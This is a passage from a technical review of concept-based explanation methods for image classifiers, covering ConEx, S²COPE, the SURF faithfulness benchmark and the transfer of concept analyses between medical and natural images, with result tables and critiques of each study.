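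The process produced 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, 348 for CUB and 189 for Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of dog breeds. Elisha and colleagues tested the combined maps in two ways. Insertion reveals the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the prediction recovers, so higher scores are better. Deletion removes those pixels first, and lower scores are better. The results for ResNet-50 were:

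| Images | Measure | ConEx | Best other method | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Insertion | 59.1 | 58.0 | 54.8 |
| ImageNet | Deletion | 8.5 | 9.5 | 12.7 |
| CUB | Insertion | 59.5 | 58.1 | 55.7 |
| CUB | Deletion | 8.2 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| Stanford Dogs | Insertion | 58.2 | 57.7 | 53.9 |
| Stanford Dogs | Deletion | 8.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

ConEx did best on every measure, but it led the next method by at most 1.4 points. It also has a built-in advantage because it chooses its weights by hiding parts of the image and measuring the drop in probability, much like the deletion test does.

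A test on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds with removable parts, is more direct because removing a part leaves a normal-looking image. ConEx scored 0.64 for how well its importance scores matched the effects of removing parts, and the next best method scored 0.61. On this scale, 0.5 means a rank correlation of zero, so 0.64 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.28.

People found ConEx's concepts fairly easy to recognise. In a study that gave 58 participants the same five-way choice as the HU-MCD study, accuracy was 72% for ConEx, 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD. ACE scored only 43% in the HU-MCD study, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Elisha and colleagues did not test HU-MCD, which is probably the closest competitor.

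The choice of concepts is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o lists what a class should look like, and the overlap threshold favours concepts on the object itself, so ConEx could miss a shortcut in the background, such as the jerseys around a basketball. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts chosen this way help keep background artefacts out of explanations, but an analyst checking for shortcuts would want to see those artefacts.

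On vision transformers, ConEx can estimate which concepts matter to a class but can't show where they appear in a particular image. Each patch exchanges information with all the others, so its activations no longer describe only that part of the image. A standard patch of 16 × 16 pixels can also contain several small features, such as a beak and an eye. ConEx builds concept vectors for these networks by averaging the middle-layer activations of the patches that overlap a segment. The average cosine similarity between the vectors and new examples of their concepts was 0.53 for the transformer ViT-Base and 0.68 for ResNet-50.

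### Choosing the concepts by hand

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) also uses differences of means to draw concept maps, but the analyst provides the concept images, and the vectors come from whole images rather than segments. When Elisha and colleagues built ConEx's vectors from whole images, insertion on ImageNet fell from 59.2 to 57.0 and deletion rose from 8.3 to 10.6, so segments seem to produce better vectors. Visual-TCAV is still more flexible for checking a specific suspicion, since the analyst can test ink marks or hospital tags without relying on a language model to suggest them.

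### Learning to propose better words

A general language model can describe a heron's beak but may not generate the terms pathologists use for the arrangement of cells, and a segmentation model may not be able to locate what those terms describe.

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trains a vision-language model, without class labels, to suggest more useful descriptions of images. The model writes several descriptions of each image, and CLIP scores how much better each one matches that image than other images in the batch. "A photo of an animal" gets a low score because it fits too many images. The model is then trained to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

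Xiang and colleagues trained the model only on photographs of plants and animals, then used it on eight datasets without further training. For each dataset, they collected the model's phrases, used CLIP to measure how well each phrase fitted each image, and trained a linear classifier on those scores:

| Dataset | Images | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Best of four other concept methods |
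|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Plants and animals | 71% | 85% | 74% |
| CUB | Birds | 75% | 85% | 82% |
| FairFace | Faces, by age group | 51% | 59% | 53% |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 65% | 79% | 71% |
| OrganCMNIST | CT slices | 68% | 91% | 79% |
| OrganMNIST3D | CT volumes | 58% | 70% | 65% |
| Galaxy10 | Galaxies | 54% | 67% | 54% |
| Gravity Spy | Gravitational-wave signals | 61% | 84% | 83% |

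The gains on medical images are striking for a model trained on wildlife, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the phrases describe the scans correctly. If CLIP gives livers and kidneys consistently different scores for "smooth oval pebble", the phrase helps the classifier even though it describes neither organ correctly. Ten volunteers strongly preferred the trained model's descriptions to the untrained model's, but they judged which was more informative, and the test covered only 39 images from several fields.

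The evidence is better for a simple shortcut in medical images. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured calibration patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. The model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without any information about the patches. Xiang and colleagues then used patch labels to choose which groups of phrases to filter on, and 95.5% of the images they flagged contained patches. After they removed the flagged images and retrained the linear classifier, adding a patch to a malignant image caused an error 59.9% of the time, down from 74.9%.

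A coloured sticker is an ideal case for S²COPE because ordinary words describe it well. The method describes images rather than the activations of an existing classifier, so it can suggest concepts for TCAV or RCAV to test but can't show by itself that a hospital's model relies on them.

| Method | What it needs | Where researchers tested it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Segments with meaningful edges | ImageNet | Loses size and proportions |
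| CLEAR-HPV | Tiles that each show one pattern | Head and neck and cervical cancer slides | Describes the disease rather than the model |
| ICE and CRAFT | Non-negative activations | ImageNet, and CUB for ICE | Unsuitable for many transformers |
| MCD | A weighted sum after the chosen layer | ImageNet | Concepts that people can't tell apart |
| HU-MCD | The same, plus accurate outlines | Ten ImageNet classes | Poor outlines on medical images |
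| SAEs | Many images | ImageNet, CT scans and other medical data | Misleading names |
| ConEx | Language and segmentation models that know the subject | ImageNet, CUB and Stanford Dogs | Misses background shortcuts |
| Visual-TCAV | Concept images from the analyst | ImageNet, in the ConEx comparison | Misses concepts that nobody suspects |
| S²COPE | A vision-language model that knows the subject | Eight datasets, three of them medical | Describes images rather than a classifier |

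## Checking whether discovered concepts account for the model's output

An explanation is clear if people understand it, and faithful if it reproduces what the model computes. People can immediately recognise a discovered concept that the classifier barely uses, so a clear explanation may not be faithful. User studies measure only clarity. For example, in one of their studies of ConEx, Elisha and colleagues checked whether participants described the same concept in similar words and different concepts in different words, neither of which involves the classifier's output.

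Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, warn that an explanation can make sense to people and still misrepresent the model. Faithful explanations can also be hard to understand. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built a classifier whose class scores are sums of concept contributions, which makes its explanations faithful by design, but they acknowledge that people may not understand the concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues developed HU-MCD because MCD's explanations can be hard for people to understand, though MCD is one of the more faithful methods in the benchmark below.

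### Why deletion tests mislead

Most researchers measure faithfulness with a deletion test. They remove the concepts that an explanation ranks highest and watch how far the model's performance falls. Kumar and Ahuja compared these tests and found that each new discovery method came with its own version:

| Method | What the test removes | What replaces it | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
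| ACE | Pixels | Grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Plausible new content | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Nothing, because the layers skip them | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Grey | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Weights in the network | Zero | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | The amount of a concept | Zero | Class score |

Some researchers reject all tests that remove a concept and measure the change in the model's output, partly because nobody knows how to remove a concept cleanly. A grey patch over a zebra's stripes also hides the curve of its flank. Setting the amount of "stripes" to zero inside the network may also remove some black-and-white contrast, because the directions that represent the two concepts may overlap.

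The choice of replacement can change which explanation scores best. Suppose a model's score is the first pixel plus three times the second, and an image has pixel values of 10 and 1. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 10, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3, so the first seems more important. But shifting the first pixel by one unit changes the score by 1, and shifting the second by one unit changes it by 3, so the second seems more important. Picard and colleagues prove that this problem affects linear models in general. When zeros are the replacement, one of the best possible explanations multiplies each pixel by its gradient, but when noise is added, the plain gradient does best. They also scored more than 15 pixel-based methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking changed with the replacement.

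The other reason is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything the model has seen, which also applies to CDISCO's masked photographs. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tested both removed information and kept images close to normal ones. For most types of replacement, the classifier still confidently predicted a class when they filled the whole image with it. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature.

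ROAR retrains the model on the altered images so that they are familiar to it, but the retrained model is no longer the one being explained. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that the shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. For example, a zebra-shaped hole still suggests a zebra.

Readers of the explanation need to know whether the listed concepts together account for the model's output. A deletion test with a good random control can't show this, though it can show that some directions matter more than others.

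### Calculating the output from the explanation

A surrogate test uses a formula, called the surrogate, to calculate class scores from the explanation alone, then compares them with the network's real scores. The test leaves the image and the network unchanged.

Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for such a test. The surrogate should be simple, because it stands for the reasoning a person would need to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores. The test should measure errors for all classes, not just the predicted one.

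Two earlier surrogate tests fail these requirements. ICE's test uses the concepts to rebuild the layer's activations, then passes them through the network's own final layer. The test doesn't use the importance scores, so they could be wrong without affecting the result. Rebuilding activations also rewards the wrong concepts. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards, which may be needed to describe the activations but not to recognise the breed.

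The second test comes from ConceptSHAP (C-SHAP), a discovery method that looks for concepts from which the network can recover its accuracy. The test's surrogate, a small neural network with about a million trained weights, may recover an output that no person could work out from the concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict how altering parts of an image changes a model's confidence in each concept. This method can reveal unstable concept explanations, but a person can't follow that many trees either.

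Kumar and Ahuja's own test, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses only a weighted sum:

class score = (importance of concept 1 × amount of concept 1) + (importance of concept 2 × amount of concept 2) + …

If a photograph contains 2 units of stripes and 3 units of grass, and their importance scores for "zebra" are 4 and −1, the surrogate's zebra score is 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5. If the network's real score is 6, the error is 1.

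The final layer of most classifiers also computes a weighted sum, so an explanation in this form can reproduce the network's output exactly, apart from a constant that the test adds back. It uses one concept vector per class, which points in the direction of the class's weight vector, and the importance score is the norm of that weight vector. However, this explanation tells a person very little.

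SURF reports two errors:

score error = average of |real score − surrogate score| over all images and classes

probability error = average over images of ½ × (sum of |real probability − surrogate probability| over all classes)

Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both give the first class the highest probability, so comparing only the top class would show no error. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. The probability error is half that sum, 0.3, which means the surrogate assigns 30% of the total probability to a different class than the network does.

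The score error shows mistakes that barely change the probabilities. If the real scores are 10, 0 and −5 and the surrogate's are 10, 2 and 1, both give the first class a probability above 0.999. The probability error is only 0.0004, but the average score error is 2.7. But the score error is harder to compare between networks because raw scores have no fixed scale.

### A check with random explanations

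No one knows the true faithfulness of an ordinary explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101 and gave each of the 101 classes one concept vector. The first explanation copied the network's final layer. The second kept the same concept vectors but drew their importance scores at random between 0 and 1. The third also drew the concept vectors at random.

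| Explanation | SURF probability error | SURF score error | Same top class, SURF | Same top class, ICE's test | Same top class, C-SHAP's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the final layer | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Right directions, random importance | 0.862 | 2.70 | 97.5% | 100% | 9% |
| Fully random | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 97.6% |

Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly. ICE's test can't detect random importance scores because it doesn't use the scores, and C-SHAP's test ranks the fully random explanation first. The C-SHAP result looks like a training failure, since the network's own directions contain all the information its surrogate needs. Kumar and Ahuja started the training with a learning rate of 0.1, which is high for the algorithm they used.

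SURF's perfect score for the first explanation is expected, because its surrogate uses the same formula as the final layer. The check is good at exposing poor tests, but it doesn't show that SURF ranks real, imperfect explanations correctly.

In the second row, the surrogate chose the right class 97.5% of the time, yet its probability error was almost as large as for a random explanation. This is probably because the importance scores were too small, which made the class scores too similar. If the network gives its top class a probability of 0.89, a surrogate that gives all 101 classes the same probability has an error of 0.88. An error of this size can therefore mean either that an explanation is meaningless or that its importance scores are on the wrong scale.

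### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven discovery methods with five concepts per output. They repeated the Caltech-101 test on two other networks:

| Method | ResNet-50, probability error | ResNet-50, same top class | VGG11, probability error | Inception V3, probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.936 | 0.847 |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.844 | 0.652 |
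| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.616 | 0.595 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.738 | 0.327 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SAE | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.567 | 0.226 |

On ResNet-50, three methods had probability errors close to or above the random explanation's 0.883. The comparison is approximate because the random explanation had one direction per class instead of five. It is also unfair to CRAFT, which found the network's top class 90.6% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the random explanation. CRAFT's directions evidently carry information about the class, and much of its error may come from the scale of its importance scores.

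The SAE dictionary held 505 concepts, five per class, with five active at a time, to match the other methods. SAEs had the lowest probability error on all three networks, but the SAE surrogate still misplaced about a fifth of the probability on ResNet-50 and more than half on VGG11. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. There is no agreed threshold for faithfulness, but a person who relied on these explanations would often be wrong about how confident the network was.

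They also tested the methods on faces. One network predicted the CelebA attributes, and a vision transformer estimated people's ages:

| Method | CelebA, attribute accuracy | CelebA, score error | Age, average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 50.7% | 6.77 | 32.6 |
| C-SHAP | 51.0% | 7.75 | Not applicable |
| CRAFT | 19.6% | 6.87 | Not applicable |
| ICE | 76.1% | 5.55 | Not applicable |
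| MCD | 96.6% | 2.83 | Not applicable |
| SAE | 81.9% | 3.16 | 3.67 |

Random guessing would get a yes-or-no attribute right about half the time, so CDISCO and C-SHAP did no better than chance. CRAFT did much worse. Its surrogate multiplies each concept's amount by its importance score and adds the products. The amounts can't be negative, and neither can the scores, which are shares of the variation in the output. The sum can't be negative either, so the surrogate probably predicted "present" for nearly every attribute, although most attributes are absent from most faces.

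The age errors measure how far the surrogate's estimate is from the network's, not from the person's real age. The network's estimates were off by 5.14 years on average. An SAE explanation that misses the network's estimate by 3.67 years gives a rough idea of the output, but one that misses it by 32.6 years is useless.

Kumar and Ahuja offer two explanations for the poor results. First, most methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. To calculate probabilities for a photograph of a piano, the surrogate also needs a score for "crab", which it has to get from concepts learned on images of crabs. Second, most methods don't require the concepts to add up to the class score. MCD and HU-MCD do, but only by including a leftover part that nobody can interpret, and Kumar and Ahuja set this part to zero.

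SURF is stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to know which parts of the picture suggested a piano, and who may not care about the crab score. But the probability of "piano" depends on every class score, so an explanation of the network's confidence has to account for the other classes.

### Can both CDISCO results be right?

CDISCO did well in its own deletion tests, which masked photographs and zeroed weights. The tests had weak controls, but even flawless tests wouldn't contradict SURF, because deletion tests don't use the size of the importance scores.

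Fel and colleagues prove that, in the layer just before the class scores, any importance scores that rank the concepts by their true contributions get the best possible result when a test deletes concept amounts. Suppose an image contains one unit each of three concepts, which contribute 5, 3 and 1 to a class score of 9. Importance scores of 5, 3 and 1 produce the same deletion order as scores of 100, 2 and 1. As weights in SURF's sum, however, the first set gives the correct score of 9 and the second gives 103. CDISCO's tests examined an earlier layer and deleted pixels and network weights instead of concept amounts, but they also used only the directions and their order.

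Graziani and colleagues designed CDISCO's importance scores to rank directions, not to serve as weights. Each is a z-score that already includes the activations, so SURF counts the activations twice when it multiplies the score by the amount of the concept.

Another problem is that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the software may return either a vector or its negative. If the program rotates the activations and gradients before multiplying them, both versions get the same importance score, but the amount of the concept changes sign. In SURF's sum, "stripes" could therefore count for or against "zebra" depending on which version the software returned.

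The benchmark version of CDISCO may also differ from the published method, which decomposes the activations of all classes together and uses the other classes to calculate importance. Kumar and Ahuja found the instructions unclear and calculated importance from images of the class alone, based on the published code and its example. They also say that CDISCO learns its directions from one class at a time, and they cite the workshop paper, which has no clustering step.

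Both results can hold because CDISCO may find directions that matter to the network but give them importance scores that are useless for calculating the output. The benchmark doesn't establish that the directions are good, however. A researcher could test them separately by replacing each importance score with the amount that one unit of the direction adds to the class score. For the final layer, this is the dot product of the direction and the class's weights. Kumar and Ahuja already used this value for MCD and HU-MCD, which gave those two methods an advantage over CDISCO. If CDISCO's error stayed high with these values, either the directions would be poor or five of them would be too few.

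### What SURF leaves out

SURF works only on the final layer, where the real calculation is a weighted sum. When concepts come from earlier layers, the non-linear steps that follow can change what a concept contributes, so a weighted sum could fail even if the concepts were right. Kumar and Ahuja leave those layers to future work. This limitation matters for CDISCO, whose main experiments used the Mixed 7b layer, and for textures and edges that a network processes early on.

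Five concepts per output is few, although it keeps explanations short. ICE's default is 10, and CRAFT and ACE use 25. Ramaswamy and colleagues put the practical limit for people at 32. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and C-SHAP improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure, so a shortage of concepts doesn't explain their errors. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many, whereas HU-MCD had done better in the deletion test in its own paper.

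A low SURF error doesn't mean people can understand the concepts, and Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting a separate measure of clarity. A low error also doesn't prove that the network uses the concepts as people interpret them. If jerseys and basketballs always appear together, a vector labelled "ball" could reproduce the score even if it responds to jerseys.

The benchmark contained no medical images. MCD did better than the SAE on CelebA, the task closest in form to a yes-or-no diagnosis, but the SAE did better on Caltech-101. The ranking could change again for a tumour classifier.

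Kumar and Ahuja presented SURF at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, and no independent group appears to have published a reply or used the test. Deletion remains common. *FACE* (2025) reports that its own discovery method gets better deletion scores than ICE and CRAFT. *CBM-Bench* (2026) sets concepts to zero to test networks that predict named concepts before the label. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied CRAFT to 90 versions of three photograph classifiers. For ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, CRAFT's scores on two deletion-based measures rose as the classifier became more accurate, but a third measure of faithfulness showed no consistent trend.

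## Moving a concept analysis between medical and natural images

The formulas for a concept score work on any image, but the score also depends on the network, the probe set and what the analyst means by the concept. An analyst who moves from tissue slides to photographs, or from photographs to scans, therefore has to rebuild most of the analysis's inputs.

The network usually changes as well, because a tumour classifier has no output for "zebra". The old concept vectors then no longer work, even if the new network has the same architecture, because two networks can hold the same information on differently rotated axes (*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, 2023). Suppose an image has activations (3, 1) in one network and the concept vector is (1, 0), which gives the image a concept value of 3. If another network stores everything rotated by 90 degrees, the activations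 are (−1, 3), the vector is (0, 1) and the value is again 3. Every image gets the same concept value in both networks, yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0. To compare a concept across networks, an analyst should compare the values that each vector gives to the same images.

### What to rebuild and what to keep

Moving a concept analysis between medical and natural images starts with replacing the concept list. Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) had to do this in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* when they tried a breast cancer diagnosis system on the bird photographs in CUB. The ultrasound version used 15 concepts that a radiologist had labelled on each lesion, such as spiculated (spiky) margins, and the mammogram version used 31. For the birds, they used 112 attributes of colour, shape and pattern. They also replaced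 the text of BI-RADS, the standard system for reporting breast images, with a short field-guide entry for each species, but most objects in photographs have no field guide.

Settings that suit one kind of image can fail on another. One method in Harmanani and colleagues' comparison discards concepts that don't help separate the classes. It often discarded nearly all the concepts on the bird images, so they had to loosen its threshold.

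Measurements used as concepts in medical images may need to be redefined for natural images. On a microscope slide, each pixel covers a fixed area of tissue, so nucleus area in pixels reflects a real size. In a photograph, a wheel's area in pixels also depends on its distance from the camera. A regression on wheel area would therefore reflect distance as well as size, so a ratio, such as the wheel's height divided by the car's, is a safer measurement.

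*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on a concept detector's error when the probe set comes from a different collection of images than the one being analysed. The limit has three parts: the error on the probe set, a measure of how much the two collections differ, and the smallest combined error that any single detector could achieve on both. The last part is close to zero only if the concept means the same thing in both collections. "Striped" probably means the same on a zebra and on a shirt, but "irregular" may not mean the same for a leaf as for a cell nucleus, where pathologists have conventions about it. Even if the meaning is the same, a single concept vector may not fit both collections, because each may need a different direction.

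The layer has to be chosen again, since RCAV gave usable results on lymph-node slides in early and late layers but on textured clothing in only two layers. The controls may also have to change. Colour is a reasonable negative control for aprons, but in pathology the shade of the stain can indicate which hospital prepared the slide, and the hospital can be correlated with the diagnosis. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest another check, which is to edit an image without changing the concept and see whether the vector's response stays the same. Their example is flipping a picture of a horse horizontally, since it still shows a horse. On a chest X-ray, a flip moves the heart to the wrong side of the body, so a slight rotation would be better.

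The analyst can keep the label-shuffling test, the correction for multiple tests, and the regression or classifier that fits the concept vectors. The analyst can also plant a known cue in training images of any kind to see whether the analysis finds it.

### Ordinary words on specialist images

Visual concept ranking tests thousands of common words at once, so Janizek and colleagues avoided most of the work of preparing a concept list. They used the method to audit multimodal models on skin photographs, chest X-rays and Imagenette.

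When OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, adding solved examples to the prompt improved its performance on darker skin but worsened it on lighter skin. To investigate this unexpected difference, the skin audit ranked concepts separately for each skin-tone group, with and without the examples. "Tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" or both significantly raised the probability of "malignant" in every case except lighter skin with examples.

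The photographs that scored highest on the purpura and petechiae vectors showed dermatologists' blue and purple ink marks. A reader could easily miss this from the names alone, because purpura and petechiae are spots caused by bleeding under the skin, which a dermatology model could plausibly detect. If the vectors tracked ink, adding ink should raise the malignancy score in the same three cases and not in the fourth. To test this, Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of plain skin with Gemini 3, drew four purple dots on each, and compared the log-probability of "malignant" with and without the dots. The results matched the prediction in all four cases.

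The match is good evidence that the vector is related to the dots, because an unrelated vector would be unlikely to predict where their effect disappears. It is less clear that the model treated the dots as ink. The pictures contained no lesion, so the model might have treated a round, dark spot as one, and the team did not test dots of another colour.

With the larger OpenFlamingo-4B, the words that lowered the malignancy score included "collar", "neck" and "teeth", and their highest-scoring images showed faces and necks. "Hair" scored high on images of scalps. Generated pictures of faces and scalps got lower malignancy scores, as predicted. Janizek and colleagues write that identical lesions got lower scores on faces and scalps, but these pictures also had no lesions. The test therefore shows that the part of the body affects the score, but not whether the model would miss a melanoma on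 the scalp.

The same model classified 400 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, as normal or abnormal. Out of about 10,000 words, "wiring" was among the top concepts for "abnormal". Its highest-scoring images showed pacemaker leads, heart-monitor leads and other devices. A device is a shortcut because it shows that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. Here the word is nearly right, but the team did not add or remove devices to confirm that they affect the model's classification.

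On Imagenette, a model with 9 billion parameters had to tell fish from golf balls, with 3,000 words as candidates. An appendix lists the top 25 words for each class:

| Class | Words that fit | Words that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | aquaculture, carp, freshwater, pike | suriname, syrian, syndicate, sphere |
| Golf ball | putting, visor, dotted, logos | acura, pantera, docs, tapestry |

Janizek and colleagues describe the fish concepts as semantically coherent, but only nine of the 25 clearly relate to fish or fishing, and one of the others, "sphere", would fit the golf ball better. They conclude from the highest-scoring images that dotted patterns and logos lead the model to predict "golf ball". This is plausible, since golf balls have dimples and often a printed logo, but they report no test of it with altered photographs.

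Wrong labels therefore occur on ordinary photographs too, where they are easier to notice. Anyone can see that "syrian" is a poor description of a carp, but "purpura" on a picture of skin sounds like a medical finding. It was probably among the dermatology terms that the team added to the list of common words. Adding specialist terms doesn't solve the problem if a general model still matches them to the images. OpenCLIP learned mostly from ordinary web pictures, and it can give "purpura" a high score for anything purple on skin. In a specialist domain, the label should only be used to retrieve a group of images. A specialist can then say what the images have in common, and researchers can test that description by editing an image.

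### Text-derived vectors on photographs and X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues replaced the general vision-language model with a medical one when they tried TextCAVs, their vectors from text alone, on chest X-rays from the MIMIC collection. They changed much else at the same time:

| Part of the analysis | ImageNet | MIMIC chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-50, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50, retrained for five labels |
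| Vision-language model | CLIP | BiomedCLIP |
| Concepts | Short phrases from a language model | Sentences from radiology reports |
| Images for learning the translation | A fifth of the training set | The whole training set, about 369,000 |
| Main check | Reading the ten top concepts | Labelling the 50 top sentences |

For each X-ray label, they counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked sentences concerned it. They did this for a network trained on the full data and for the one in which they had made support devices a shortcut for atelectasis:

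| Label | Relevant sentences, full data | Relevant sentences, planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 74% | 76% |
| Atelectasis | 56% | 4% |
| Enlarged heart | 94% | 90% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 90% | 80% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 100% |

Only atelectasis shows the large drop, as it should. The 56% for the ordinary network may be partly due to the classifier rather than the vectors, because atelectasis was also the label the classifier detected worst (AUROC 0.73, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the others).

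There is no matching figure for ImageNet, only the finding that the top concepts were related to their classes. That result is easy to get when a language model supplies the vocabulary by listing what people see around each class. A competition to find faults that the organisers had planted in ImageNet classifiers provides better evidence. TextCAVs came third, and the team also used it to identify all four of the competition's secret faults.

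The method found planted cues in both medical and natural images after the team adapted the encoder and the vocabulary. Whether the X-rays needed a medical encoder is unknown, because the team did not test ordinary CLIP on them.

Report sentences, unlike short phrases, can also combine several findings and compare them with earlier scans. One of the top sentences for an enlarged heart mentions both the enlargement and a metallic prosthesis whose position is "unchanged". A high score doesn't show which of these details the classifier used, and the classifier never received the earlier image that "unchanged" refers to. Splitting such sentences into single findings and removing comparisons with earlier scans would make the scores easier to interpret.

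### When the labelling model changes with the network

Changing the vision-language model can produce what looks like a difference between domains. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network trained on mammograms learns more mammography concepts than one trained on photographs. The method labels each unit in a network with a phrase from a fixed list. A vision-language model scores how well every phrase fits every probe image, and the unit gets the phrase whose scores best match its activations. The list had 763 phrases, 369 about mammography and 394 everyday words.

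One comparison used two EfficientNet-B5 networks and a probe set of mammograms. One network was trained on ImageNet. The other, the image encoder of Mammo-CLIP, was trained further on mammograms paired with radiology reports. The mammogram-trained network matched more phrases of both kinds, and its strongest categories were consistently radiological. The labels for the ImageNet-trained network included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

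This result fits the expectation, but a different model produced the labels for each network. The mammogram-trained network's labels came from Mammo-CLIP, which had learned to match mammograms with reports. The other network's labels came from a model that combined an image encoder trained on ImageNet with a text encoder trained on biomedical text, and apparently the two encoders had not been trained to match images with text. Those labels could therefore be close to arbitrary, regardless of what the network had learned.

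A fairer test in an appendix used ordinary CLIP to label both networks, with 5,000 probe photographs from Imagenette and ImageWoof (a subset of ImageNet with ten dog breeds). The ranking reversed, with the ImageNet-trained network matching more phrases, including more of the mammography ones. Those matches can't show knowledge of mammography, because the probe set contained no mammograms. A count of matched medical phrases is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned medicine, especially when the probe images aren't medical.

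The everyday words provide a rough control for the specialist labels. With Mammo-CLIP as the labelling model and mammograms as probes, the mammogram-trained network matched 298 phrases and missed 465, including 129 about mammography. It matched 65% of the mammography phrases and 15% of the everyday words. Many of the missed phrases were also ones it should not have matched. Of the 54 missed mammography phrases left after removing near-duplicates, 24 described things that appear on ultrasound or MRI.

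The specialist model's labels still had errors, but milder ones than the general model's "tattoo" for ink. They named the right object but added details that the images didn't support. All five top labels for one unit contained "calcification", and the images that activated it most did show calcium deposits. But a radiologist could confirm only three of the labels, because nobody can identify a "stable" calcification from a single image and the "secretory" type was not there. Another unit responded to breast implants, but one of its labels was "peri-implant fluid", which doesn't show on mammograms. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that a single keyword drives such matches.

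The same framework gives an image-only ResNet-101 built for breast screening lower similarity scores and more everyday labels than it gives Mammo-CLIP's encoder. Training with reports may give a network more recognisable concepts, but the two networks also differ in architecture and training data, and Mammo-CLIP's encoder has the advantage of being part of the labelling model.

Further training can change the labels even on the same kind of image. After Salahuddin and colleagues trained the mammogram network to detect suspicious calcifications, its last layer newly matched seven calcification phrases, mostly for harmless types. It no longer matched "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. An analyst should relearn the vectors after any retraining.

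### Clinical concepts and birds

Harmanani and colleagues worked with concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and then use only those to predict the label. These networks have their explanations built in, so the experiments don't test concept attribution directly. They do compare several sources of concepts on breast ultrasound, mammograms and birds:

| Method | Source of the concepts | Ultrasound, AUROC | Mammograms, AUROC | Birds, accuracy |
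|---|---|---|---|---|
| General CLIP (ViT-L/14) | None | 0.935 | 0.824 | 85.7% |
| BiomedCLIP | None | 0.890 | 0.779 | Not tested |
| Bottleneck on general CLIP | Human labels | 0.918 | 0.818 | 67.0% |
| Original bottleneck | Human labels | 0.848 | 0.796 | 62.9% |
| Label-free bottleneck | Language model | 0.600 | 0.700 | 74.3% |
| MedCBR, their own system | Human labels and guideline text | 0.942 | 0.840 | 86.1% |

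The label-free bottleneck, which takes its concepts from a language model, did better than the original bottleneck, which uses human labels, on birds and much worse on ultrasound. The domain may explain this, since a language model has read many descriptions of wings and beaks and probably fewer of echo patterns. But the difference may also reflect how the figures were obtained. The bird figures for both methods come from earlier publications, while Harmanani and colleagues ran the medical tests themselves and tuned each method separately. Some of their own results do support the bird half of the pattern, because concepts from a language model clearly outperformed the official bird attributes with another method.

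Forcing predictions through concepts also reduces performance much more on some datasets than others. General CLIP lost 0.017 AUROC on ultrasound and 0.006 on mammograms, but 18.7 percentage points of accuracy on birds. The number of classes is a more likely cause than the kind of image, because 15 concepts can capture most of the difference between benign and malignant lesions, while 112 attributes may not be enough to separate 200 species. AUROC and accuracy also can't be compared directly.

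General CLIP did better than BiomedCLIP on both medical tasks, which complicates the advice to use a medical vision-language model for medical images. A version of CLIP with a smaller image encoder also did better than BiomedCLIP, by 0.011 on ultrasound and 0.019 on mammograms. General CLIP was better at detecting most of the individual concepts too, but it was weaker on a few that depend on how the machine forms the image, such as tissue brightness on ultrasound and calcifications on mammograms. An analyst could therefore test both encoders on a small set of labelled images and choose between them for each concept.

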